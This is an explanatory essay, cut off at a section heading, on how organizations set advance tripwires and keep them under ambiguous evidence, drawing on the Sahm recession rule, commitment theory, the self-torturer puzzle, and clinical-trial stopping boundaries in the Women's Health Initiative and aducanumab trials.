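# How organizations set tripwires in advance and keep them when the evidence is ambiguous

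## What a tripwire is and why organizations set one in advance

A tripwire is an advance commitment to take a specified action if a specified sign appears. Volcano observatories, health agencies, drug trial sponsors and AI developers all set tripwires, usually because they expect that whoever is in charge at the critical moment will have strong reasons to carry on. The commitment is fairly easy to keep when the sign is unmistakable, but harder when the evidence doesn't settle whether the danger has reached the threshold.

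The economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send a lump sum to individuals at the start of a recession. According to The Hamilton Project, the policy group that published the plan, the payments would fall due when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least 0.50 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. Congress never adopted the payments, but forecasters began using the signal and named it the Sahm rule. Unemployment rose from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.3 percent in July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), and the rule was triggered in August. Sahm told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, that she was not concerned that the country was in a recession at that moment. Three days later, in Anstey (2024), *The U.S. is 'uncomfortably close' to a recession,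 says Sahm Rule creator*, she said it was uncomfortably close to one. Employment was still growing, which the Congressional Research Service called inconsistent with a recession.

Sahm's plan has the five parts of a complete tripwire. The *indicator* is the quantity being watched, here the averaged unemployment rate. The *threshold* is the value that triggers action, 0.50 points above the recent low. The *judge* decides whether the indicator has passed the threshold, and Sahm left that to a calculation from official statistics. The *action* was a round of payments worth 0.7 percent of GDP. The *conditions for standing down* determine when the action ends. Under Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, payments would continue in later years only if unemployment had risen by at least 2.0 points in total. Many real tripwires lack one or two of these parts, most often the judge or the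 conditions for standing down, and people then have to improvise them under pressure.

### Why anyone binds a later self

A tripwire's value needs explaining, because the people in charge later will know more than the people who wrote the rule, and could do what it requires anyway if it still looked right. The best-known explanation comes from the theory of bargaining. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Merely announcing that limit does little. If the seller holds out for $17,000, the buyer is still $3,000 better off paying than walking away. The buyer therefore has reason to abandon the limit once bargaining starts, even though it was useful to be firm about it beforehand, and the seller can work this out too.

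If the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, then a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He would walk away, so a seller who sees the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more. But Schelling noticed that the seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. This kind of commitment is therefore firmer when the person who can waive it is harder to reach.

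Schelling's story involves an opponent to impress, but Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same difficulty in a government that wants only what is best for its citizens. Their example is a flood plain on which, all things considered, nobody should build. The government announces that it will never pay for levees there. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build anyway, and the government pays for the levees.

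As an invented example, suppose living on the plain is worth $2 million to the settlers, levees cost the public $10 million, and floods without levees would do $15 million of damage. If nobody settles there, the net value is zero. If people do settle, the net loss is $8 million with levees and $13 million without. Before anyone moves in, refusing to build levees is the best plan, because settlers who believe the refusal will stay away. Once they have moved in, keeping to the plan costs an extra $5 million. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, which means that the plan that is best at the start stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, although nobody's aims have changed and nothing unforeseen has happened.

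Let *S* be social welfare, *x*₁ what people do first, and *π*₂ what the government does second. An official who chooses *π*₂ only when its turn comes takes *x*₁ as given, and so leaves out one term: the effect of the expected *π*₂ on *x*₁, multiplied by the effect of *x*₁ on *S*. Unless that term is zero, choosing the best action at each date gives a worse result than following a rule. Kydland and Prescott insist that this is true even if the official weighs the whole future correctly. Nothing makes the later official count how the expectation of a decision affected choices that other people have already made. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same conduct in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances, and a tripwire is the second kind.

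Kydland and Prescott say their result concerns games against rational agents, as opposed to games against nature, so it does not apply directly to a volcano or a drug's side effects. Their argument still applies to the people around the hazard, who act on what they expect decision-makers to do. Residents who expect officials to put off an evacuation order have less reason to pack, and a project team that expects its deadline to take priority over its safety limit has little reason to prepare an alternative.

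People also have a simpler reason to bind themselves, which doesn't involve a second party. They give extra weight to rewards that are close in time, so they may choose a small reward that is about to arrive over a larger, later one that they preferred when both were far off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, at each payday, prefers one more indulgence first. One remedy it describes is a savings scheme with a withdrawal penalty. Another is that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens began to sing and told them to ignore his later orders.

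### What gradual change adds

Much of what organizations watch for arrives gradually, so there may be no moment that feels like the one the promise was about, whereas Odysseus could tell when the singing had started. Schelling illustrates the problem in *The Art of Commitment* with a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his bare feet submerged, which is not yet being "in" the water. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He starts to wade, going no deeper at first, and a little later argues that it all averages out because he goes back and forth. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

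That child is testing someone else's rule, but the philosopher Warren Quinn showed that a person alone, with full information and no wish to cheat, can follow the same course. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990, reprinted 1994), someone agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000 in steps of one. Once a week he may try all the settings and compare them. The dial then returns to where it was, and he must leave it there or advance it by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, but he may never turn the dial back.

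The current rises so little from one setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference. At setting 0, he compares staying put with moving to 1, which feels the same to him and brings $10,000 more, so he advances. The same comparison leads him to advance at 1, at 200, and at 700, where he is already in pain but one more step would not make it noticeably worse. Each choice looks sound, but at setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0, which the terms forbid. His preferences form a loop, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Being free to experiment with the settings does not save him, because he knew from the first week how the high ones feel and still had no particular week in which stopping was better than going on.

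Some philosophers deny that the loop is rational, and Budolfson (2024) sets out their reply in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Each further $10,000 is worth a little less to the man as he gets richer, while each unit of current adds some suffering, so at some setting the next step must do more harm than good, whether or not he can feel it. That seems right, but it gives the man at the dial very little help, because Budolfson grants that he could be at the best setting without being able to tell.

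He can avoid this by deciding in advance where to stop. Suppose he resolves at setting 0 to stop at 50, with half a million dollars and no serious discomfort. When he reaches 50, he has to ask whether to abandon his plan, as well as whether 51 feels worse. His only reason to continue is that one more step is imperceptible and pays $10,000, and that reason will be just as good at 51 and at 510. If he accepts it once, he should expect to accept it every week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a rational planner keeps to a plan when he expects to regret where repeated adjustments would lead.

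The choice of 50 is arbitrary, since nothing happens at 50 that does not happen at 49 or 51, and the man could as sensibly have picked 60. The line works only if he treats it as special, but the $10,000 he is offered every week gives him a reason to stop doing so. He therefore faces the argument for moving the line just as he reaches it, and that argument is hard to answer because each of its premises is true. Schelling thought some arbitrariness unavoidable in any commitment precise enough for others to check, and looked for features that would help a line to hold. Bargainers can hold firm at $2.00 an hour but hardly at $2.07½, because a continuous scale has few natural stopping points apart from round numbers. A stated principle that happens to yield $2.07½ may also help them hold firm at that figure.

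Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object that no fixed line is necessary. Someone surfing the web while a memo is due has to stop in time to write it, but doesn't have to choose the minute beforehand. That may well be true for a single person. But if an organization promises only to stop in good time, the people collecting the weekly $10,000 get to judge when that is.

### False alarms, misses and three kinds of ambiguity

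A threshold can produce a *false alarm*, which is acting when the danger was not there, or a *miss*, which is failing to act when it was. With a given indicator, an organization can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. In late July 2024 the Sahm reading stood at 0.43, according to Fortune (2024). A threshold of 0.40 would already have triggered the payments, while one of 0.55 would have held them back even in August, when the reading was 0.53. Output kept growing for the rest of that year, so payments in August would have been a false alarm. According to the research group Employ America, people tend to build recession rules so that they never give a false positive, and such a rule can fail to trigger while a recession is already under way. A related indicator, designed by the economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, usually passes its threshold of 0.3 points only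 after the recession has begun. That delay is tolerable for responding to a recession but makes the indicator little use for preventing one.

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves boundary cases, which have three causes. One is noisy measurement. The Wikipedia article *Sahm rule* reports that the usual calculation gave 0.53 for July 2024, while the blogger Mike Shedlock got 0.49 by computing the unemployment rate to more decimal places than the published figure carries. The two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Revisions to official data can also undo a reading after people have acted on it.

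Another cause of ambiguity is that the indicator measures the danger only indirectly. The proposed stimulus payments were meant to counter recessions, and unemployment served as a proxy for recession. Unemployment normally rises because firms are cutting jobs, but it can also rise because more people are looking for work. Sahm thought immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic were having that effect in 2024. Even an exact reading of 0.53 would not have settled whether the rise meant a recession.

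The remaining cause is vague wording, as in the order to stay out of the water. Sahm's formula largely avoided it. Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland, depending on whether the attack looked like the prelude to an assault on Taiwan. The stated action can also be vague. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan promised more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Because it had not fixed the base amounts, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut any country's aid. Schelling worried that when the time comes to enforce a loose limit, both sides would rather not, and the wording lets them agree that the limit has not yet been reached.

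Evidence can be ambiguous because of noise, a poor proxy or loose wording in the tripwire, and each needs a different remedy. More data reduces noise but doesn't fix a poor proxy, which needs a second indicator of a different kind. Loose wording has to be tightened before the event. The burden of proof, the rule about which side must make its case, settles any doubt that remains.

### The case against binding oneself

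Sahm published her plan in 2019, before the pandemic disturbed the labor market. If Congress had enacted it, the Treasury would have owed the public 0.7 percent of GDP in August 2024, based on a signal that Sahm distrusted. The government was already heading for a deficit of about $2 trillion that year, according to the magazine Reason. A rule set in advance can require the wrong action because the people writing it don't know what circumstances it will apply to. They can add an escape clause, which lets the commitment be set aside under stated conditions, but they have to choose those conditions with the same limited knowledge.

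Budolfson raises this objection to the self-torturer's plan. A man at setting 0 has never lived with the pain or the money, so he has no idea whether to write down 15 or 400. Budolfson advises him to keep advancing until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop. He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. On each day *n*, the player may stop and keep the winnings or stay in, gaining $10,000 if the number is greater than *n* and losing $100 if it is not. The right strategy is to stay in until the first loss.

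The advice depends heavily on the loss being only $100. On day *n*, with no loss so far, 1,001 − *n* numbers remain possible and one of them brings a loss that day, so staying in is worthwhile as long as $10,000 × (1,000 − *n*) exceeds the size of the loss. With a $100 loss, that holds through day 999. With a $9 million loss, it holds only through day 99. The player should then quit even though nothing has gone wrong, and he could have worked out when to quit before the game began. Learning by overshooting suits dangers that do little harm when overshot and are easy to recognize afterwards, and people seldom build tripwires for those.

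Budolfson is more convincing when he says that a sensible planner should revise the plan on learning something new, for instance that the pain is milder than expected. But at setting 50, a man who has learned this and a man who merely wants another $10,000 will give the same argument for revising the plan. Schelling called the second man's argument casuistry and listed it among the standard tactics of bargaining. Someone who wants to give way looks for an interpretation of the original commitment under which he has not given way.

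## Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

A large clinical trial can last for years, so someone has to check the results along the way. If the new treatment is harming patients, they should stop taking it, and if it is saving lives, the patients on placebo should have it too. But anyone who checks often enough is likely to see a result that seems to justify stopping, even if the treatment does nothing. Statisticians therefore set thresholds called *stopping boundaries* before the results come in, and an independent committee checks the results against them.

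### Why repeated looks mislead

Statisticians often express the difference between two groups of patients as a *Z-score*. This is the observed difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If a treatment has no effect, Z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5 percent of trials. Researchers conventionally call such a result significant and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, but the risk is 5 percent only if they test once.

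Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how the risk of a false positive grows when researchers repeat a significance test as data accumulate. The risk rises almost at once, and with unlimited testing a false positive is certain. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978), the chance of at least one false positive when testing at the 5 percent level is 8 percent after two tests, 14 percent after five, 19 percent after ten and 37 percent after a hundred.

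Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5 percent level, would give a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower for five looks at a single trial because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar. A researcher who stops at the first significant result can truthfully report that it passed the usual test. The mistake is the policy of stopping at whichever look succeeds, much as the self-torturer's mistake lies in the whole series of turns of the dial rather than in any one of them.

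Statisticians had been working on the problem since the Second World War. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* traces this work to Abraham Wald, whose method had inspectors keep testing while the results stayed in a "zone of indifference". Manufacturers used it for quality control, but it was never widely adopted in medicine, possibly because a trial run that way might never end. Peter Armitage then proposed stricter significance levels for stopping early, in designs that tested after every pair of patients. Stuart Pocock made this practical in 1977 with a *group sequential* design, which tested only a few times, at equal intervals.

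### Three boundaries and a spending function

The three best-known boundaries all keep the overall risk of a false positive at or near 5 percent, but they spread that risk differently over the trial. The table gives the Z-score needed to stop at each of five equally spaced looks. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a Z-score at least that far from zero if the treatment has no effect.

| Look | Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
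|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.001) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Pocock's threshold is the same at every look, and is 2.41 when there are five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold at look *k* of *K* is *c*√(*K*/*k*). With five looks, *c* is 2.04, so the first look requires 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives both thresholds in a more general form, which makes it clearer why O'Brien and Fleming's falls. They require the same accumulated lead of one group over the other at every look. A few early patients can produce a high Z-score by luck, but they can hardly produce a lead that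 large.

The Haybittle-Peto boundary is closer to a rule of thumb. As *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes it, researchers require a p-value below 0.001 to stop a trial at any interim look, then use the usual 0.05 threshold at the end. With four interim looks and a final analysis, the overall risk of a false positive can't exceed 5.4 percent, the sum of the five separate risks, and most people ignore the excess over 5 percent.

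The boundaries can disagree, as they do in this invented trial, which plans to enroll 1,000 patients, half on a drug and half on placebo. At the second look, with 200 patients followed up in each group, 40 have died on placebo and 22 on the drug, or 20 percent against 11 percent. The standard error of that 9-point difference is about 3.6 points, so Z is 2.49. That is enough to stop under Pocock's boundary but well short of the O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto boundaries. If the trial continues and the third look finds 60 deaths among 300 placebo patients and 36 among 300 on the drug, Z is 2.67, which crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary but not Haybittle-Peto.

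All three boundaries are legitimate ways of limiting the same risk, so none of these answers is the correct one. Pocock's boundary gives a trial more chance of stopping early but requires a stronger result at the end. A trial that finishes with Z at 2.2 has failed by Pocock's boundary and succeeded by the other two. A committee that had not chosen a boundary beforehand could find a respectable statistical argument for whichever decision it already preferred.

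All the thresholds in the table assume that the looks take place on schedule, but meetings move and patients enroll at unpredictable rates. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its allowance for false positives, and working out each threshold when the look arrives. Let *t* be the fraction of the planned information collected so far, for instance the number of deaths to date divided by the number the trial will need. A *spending function* *α*(*t*) gives the total risk of a false positive that the trial may have run by that point. It starts at zero and reaches the full allowance *α* when *t* = 1. The version that imitates O'Brien and Fleming is

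*α*(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z*/√*t*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that makes *α*(1) equal to *α*. A two-sided 5 percent test allows 2.5 percent in each direction, which makes *z* 2.24. Counting both directions, the trial has then spent about 0.0001 percent after a fifth of the data, 0.08 percent after two fifths, 0.8 percent after three fifths and 2.4 percent after four fifths. A Pocock-like alternative, *α*(*t*) = *α* ln(1 + (e − 1)*t*), spends almost 1.5 percent by the first look.

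At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that, if the treatment does nothing, the chance of first crossing it at that look equals the newly released allowance. Suppose the committee planned its first look at 20 percent of the data but can't meet until 30 percent is in. The function lowers the threshold from 4.88 to 3.93, so nobody has to negotiate a new one. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that researchers can change the number of looks during a trial if they specified the function beforehand. They lose some protection against false positives if they add a look because the last result was close.

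### The committee that reads the boundary

In 1967 an outside advisory group told the US National Heart Institute that someone had to watch the accumulating results of its trials to keep patients safe. Because people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be fully objective about those results, the group recommended a separate committee, now usually called a *data monitoring committee* or a data and safety monitoring board.

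FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes how these committees should work. The trial's sponsor or steering committee usually appoints the members, who are mostly clinicians in the relevant specialties. At least one should be a biostatistician, and an especially risky trial may need an ethicist. Members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors apart from their fee. The FDA also advises against appointing people with well-known strong views on the treatment, but it acknowledges that too strict a standard of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers.

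Only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports should see outcomes compared by treatment group. The sponsor and the investigators may attend an open session on topics such as recruitment and missing data, but they leave before the committee discusses the comparison in a closed session. Labeling the groups A and B does not make the figures safe to share, because a reader may guess which is which. This secrecy keeps people from changing how they run the trial in response to a trend. It also helps keep the boundary in place, because a sponsor that doesn't know how close the results are to the boundary has no reason to argue for moving it.

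The committee's charter sets out who belongs, what makes a quorum, when members meet, what data they will see, who may attend which session and what they may recommend. It should also contain the statistical plan for stopping early. All members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, ideally before the first patient enrolls. According to the FDA, the charter should state that members will not help redesign the trial once they have seen the comparison between treatment groups.

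The committee can only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. US regulations do not require a committee except in some emergency research that enrolls patients without their consent. A sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop for harm would be under heavy pressure to justify its decision, but it is also the party with the most reason to continue.

The formal guidance was still changing in 2026. In July, *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), from the research services firm Advarra, urged sponsors to update their charters in line with the FDA text, which was still a draft. Regulators also draft common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its general standard for running trials, E6(R3), is the furthest along. Pharmya's *EMA releases ICH E6 (R3) Guideline for Good Clinical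 Practice* reports that the principles and first annex took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and that a second annex follows in January 2027. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, covers trials that change course according to interim results and went out for consultation in June 2025. Eglovitch's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026) reported in February that drug companies broadly liked the guideline but objected to having to justify such designs more fully than ordinary ones.

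### Why boundaries are guidelines

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, uses the term "stopping guidelines", and most committees treat their boundaries as guidelines. A boundary usually concerns a single outcome, but committee members must consider everything that happens to the patients. When a trial crosses its boundary for benefit, the FDA wants the committee and the sponsor to ask whether they also know enough about safety, how long the benefit lasts and important subgroups. Committees may also recommend stopping a trial for futility, meaning it is unlikely to succeed if it continues, as happened with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

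If a committee continues a trial after a result has crossed the boundary for benefit, the risk of a false positive can only fall, because the committee has given up a chance to declare success. If it stops and declares a benefit before the result crosses the boundary, the risk rises above the level set in the trial's design. Continuing past the boundary may still be against patients' interests, since some of them go without a treatment that probably works.

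Committees usually demand less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The FDA endorses this, but says it may be worth waiting for a more precise estimate of the harm if the treatment also appears to be working. Trial designers can build this lower standard for harm into the boundaries, as the designers of the Women's Health Initiative did.

### The hormone trial that crossed its boundary

The Women's Health Initiative, a large prevention research program sponsored by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), included two trials of hormone therapy in women past menopause. One compared estrogen plus progestin with a placebo in 16,608 women with a uterus. The other compared estrogen alone with a placebo in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. Observational studies had suggested that hormone users had 40 to 50 percent less heart disease, and the trials were meant to find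 out whether the hormones were the cause. The main safety concern was breast cancer.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring plan was developed. The account is well informed but not neutral, because the trials' own statisticians and NHLBI staff wrote it. The planners made up a set of interim results for the point when two thirds of the data would be in, and asked each member of the monitoring board whether to stop, continue or call it undecidable. The answers showed that members cared most about heart disease and breast cancer. Members also learned how their colleagues thought before they had real results to judge.

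Hormones might prevent some diseases and cause others, so the planners added a *global index*. It counted each woman's first serious event from a list that included heart disease, stroke, blood clots in the lung, breast and colorectal cancer, hip fracture and death from other causes. The planners considered weighting the diseases by severity but could not settle on the weights. Anderson and colleagues think the index's most important feature may have been that the planners fixed the list in advance, so nobody could choose the outcomes to suit the results.

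The plan required two conditions before the board would consider stopping for harm. At least one disease had to cross its own O'Brien-Fleming boundary, and the Z-score for the global index had to be below −1.0, where a negative score means more events among women on hormones. Because the volunteers were healthy, the planners allowed a 10 percent risk of a false alarm for harm but only 5 percent for benefit. They assigned the full 10 percent to breast cancer and divided another 10 percent among the other diseases, so each of those needed stronger evidence. The board formally approved the plan in early 1998, after its first official interim analysis, although the text had been nearly final for a year.

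The planners of the Women's Health Initiative expected hormones to act slowly, so they gave early events little weight. The weight rose from zero when a woman joined to full strength after three years for heart disease and stroke, and after ten years for cancer. This was reasonable if early differences were mostly due to chance, but it made the indicator insensitive to early harm, which then appeared. In August 1998 another trial reported that the same combination of hormones raised the risk of heart disease in the first year among women who already had it. The Women's Health Initiative's interim data looked similar.

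The board responded by asking for unweighted statistics alongside the weighted ones. It rejected other changes, such as redefining the outcomes, because the reasons for them came mainly from the trial's own results, and acting on those would have raised the risk of error. The board was more willing to amend its rule because of evidence from outside the trial than evidence from inside it, and this distinction is a workable test for the problem of the two men at setting 50.

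By early 2000 women on the combined pills were having more heart attacks, strokes and lung clots, at levels that would have counted as significant in a single test, but no disease had crossed its stopping boundary. The board told the NHLBI to inform participants of the risk, and did so again in 2001, while recommending that the trials continue. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues recall in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, the board's own 2007 account, that members spent several years deliberating over what to recommend about this unexpected harm. Warning participants let the board act without stopping the trials, an option the plan's boundaries did not provide.

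Breast cancer finally triggered the plan. Data to the end of February 2002 showed 160 cases among 8,506 women on hormones and 116 among 8,102 on placebo. The weighted Z-score was −3.19, past the boundary of −2.32, and the global index was also below its limit. The board's next meeting was about eight weeks away, so the statisticians ran an extra analysis on data to the end of April to guard against a chance finding. The breast cancer score had shrunk to −2.92 but was still past the boundary. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the director of the NHLBI, who was at the meeting, accepted. The decision, which ended the trial about three years early, became public on 9 July, according to Speroff's *WHI Trial Arm With E/P Finds An Increase In Breast Cancer*.

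The table gives the Z-scores from the February 2002 analysis and from the analysis of estrogen alone that the board faced in late 2003. Unweighted scores are in brackets.

| Outcome | Estrogen plus progestin, 2002 | Harm boundary | Estrogen alone, 2003 | Harm boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −3.19 (−2.05) | −2.32 | 1.87 (2.02) | −2.03 |
| Heart disease | −1.23 (−2.09) | −3.25 | 0.39 (−0.07) | −2.79 |
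| Stroke | −2.33 (−2.41) | −3.25 | −2.54 (−2.69) | −2.79 |
| Lung clots | −2.17 (−3.23) | −3.25 | −1.23 (−1.43) | −2.79 |
| Global index | −1.62 (−2.38) | −1.00 | −0.22 (−0.41) | −1.00 |

The 2002 decision was less clear-cut than it looks, because it depended on how the planners had chosen years before to weight the scores. On the unweighted scores, breast cancer had not reached its boundary, and lung clots had missed theirs by 0.02. The weighting was credible because the planners had chosen it before they knew how it would affect the decision.

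The researchers then published unweighted results because these were simpler to understand. They showed a 26 percent increase in breast cancer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from no increase to a 59 percent increase. Some critics concluded that the finding was shaky. Anderson and colleagues concede that showing the planned analysis with the main results might have prevented those doubts.

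### The hormone trial that stopped without crossing one

The board let the estrogen-alone trial continue in 2002 because its risks and benefits were roughly in balance. When members met again in November 2003, they could not agree, and later conference calls did not settle the disagreement. There had been 144 strokes among 5,310 women on estrogen and 106 among 5,429 on placebo. The stroke rate was 41 percent higher on estrogen, the same increase as with the combined pills, and the test statistic was close to the stopping boundary but had not reached it. Estrogen had no effect on heart disease, but the women taking it had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, less breast cancer.

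A few more strokes would still not have met the plan's conditions for stopping. In each group, 623 women had had an event counted in the global index, so the index was nowhere near the required −1.0. The planners had added it to discourage a hasty stop when a treatment had both good and bad effects, and it was doing so here. But the index counted a stroke and a hip fracture equally, and a board member could reasonably have thought that a healthy volunteer would not consider them equal.

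Because the board was undecided, the NHLBI formed a separate committee to review the results, and then stopped the trial itself. Anderson and colleagues date this to February 2004, while *More from the Women's Health Initiative* (Speroff, 2004) gives 2 March. The institute stopped the trial because of the strokes and because continuing was unlikely to show either protection for the heart or harm to the breast. The women had taken part for nearly seven years on average, and the trial had only about another year to run.

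The institute did not break the plan, which specified when the board would consider stopping but did not guarantee that the trial would otherwise continue. The weakness was in how the decision was made. The boundaries did not settle what to do if the board was divided, so the sponsor convened another group and then decided for itself. That seems defensible when a public agency is ending its own expensive trial to spare volunteers. A company that followed the same procedure, convening a second committee after its first failed to agree, and then continued its trial would deserve more suspicion.

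### How much early stopping exaggerates

A boundary limits the chance of announcing a benefit that doesn't exist, but it doesn't ensure that the announced benefit is the right size. In the invented trial, the difference at the second look must reach almost 12 points to cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. If the drug really lowers the death rate by 8 points, luck has to add nearly 4 more for the trial to stop at that look, and its report will then overstate the effect by about half.

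*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had addressed the same 63 questions without stopping early for benefit. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. Relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it. For each question, Bassler's team divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others.

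The relative risk in trials stopped early was, on average, 0.71 times that in the other trials, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment cut the risk by 20 percent in the other trials, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of 43 percent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

The exaggeration depended mostly on how many outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, the trial had recorded when it stopped. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500 and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Three quarters of the stopped trials had a formal stopping rule, but having one made no significant difference once Bassler's team accounted for the number of events. They concluded that a rule should require a large number of events before a trial can stop.

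Other statisticians had already argued that the problem was smaller. Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney reviewed cancer trials that had stopped or reported early and found that the results seldom changed much with longer follow-up. Freidlin and Korn's simulations suggested that the bias is slight when the true effect is large. Steven Goodman argued that early stopping is not in itself evidence that a particular estimate is wrong. Bassler and colleagues accepted Goodman's point but replied that the simulations did not cover treatments with little or no effect. A doctor reading about a stopped trial, they said, doesn't know whether the treatment's true effect is large or close to zero.

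The comparison may also overstate the bias. When several trials of one drug all have stopping rules, those whose early results are favorable by chance stop, and the remaining trials tend to understate the drug's benefit. This probably accounts for only part of the gap, since just 13 percent of the comparison trials reported having a stopping rule. Bassler's team also compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones, and got a ratio of 0.85. That figure understates the bias, because the stopped trials are on both sides of the comparison. The average exaggeration probably lies between the two estimates. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013), Bassler, Montori and colleagues still held that the exaggeration can be large when events are few.

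Findings of harm are open to the same bias, according to the 2010 paper. The breast cancer score in the hormone trial did shrink between February and April 2002, although the trial, with 276 cases, was not among the smallest. Committees accept more exaggeration when the finding is harm because healthy people lose relatively little from a false alarm about a preventive pill.

When a treatment works, waiting for more events harms the patients in the trial who don't receive it. In the invented example, 20 of the next 100 placebo patients died between the second and third looks, compared with 14 of the next 100 on the drug. But waiting also gave later patients a more accurate estimate of how much the drug reduces deaths, which moved from 45 percent to 40 percent.

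## The aducanumab trials and a futility rule that was disputed after it fired

A *futility rule* sets in advance how unlikely a trial's success must look before its monitoring committee considers stopping it. Stopping spares patients the risks of a drug that won't help them. The rule can err by ending a trial that would have succeeded (a false alarm) or by letting one that will fail continue (a miss). In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped both of its large trials of aducanumab, an antibody meant to treat Alzheimer's disease, after they met a futility rule. By October the company had decided that one of them had succeeded after all.

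### Conditional power

Many futility rules rely on *conditional power*, the chance that a trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about how well the treatment will do from then on. In *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab*, Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023) describe a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a true benefit of 10 units. Halfway through, the estimated benefit is only 5. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 13.5, so the treatment could still have no benefit or the full 10 units.

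To reach significance, this trial needs a final estimate of about 6.05. That estimate will be the average of the two halves, so the second half must come out at 7.1 or more. The standard error for half a trial is about 4.4 units. The chance that the second half reaches 7.1 is about 75 percent if the true benefit is 10, 32 percent if it is 5 (in line with the data so far), and 5 percent if it is zero. A rule to stop the trial when this chance is below 20 percent would therefore end it only if the true benefit is assumed to be zero.

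Suppose that a second, concurrent trial of the same treatment has an interim estimate of −5. A statistician who believes the treatment works equally well in both trials will average the two estimates and assume a benefit of zero from then on. The first trial's conditional power drops from 32 percent to 5 percent, and the trial stops even though its own data have not changed.

Averaging usually makes sense because two trials give a more precise estimate than one. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that a trial judged on its own results, with a 20 percent cutoff at the halfway point, has a 9.2 percent chance of a false alarm even if the treatment is as good as hoped. Averaging two such trials halves that chance to 4.6 percent. But if the treatment works in one trial and does nothing in the other, the first trial's chance of a false alarm rises to 17 percent.

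### Two trials and one forecast

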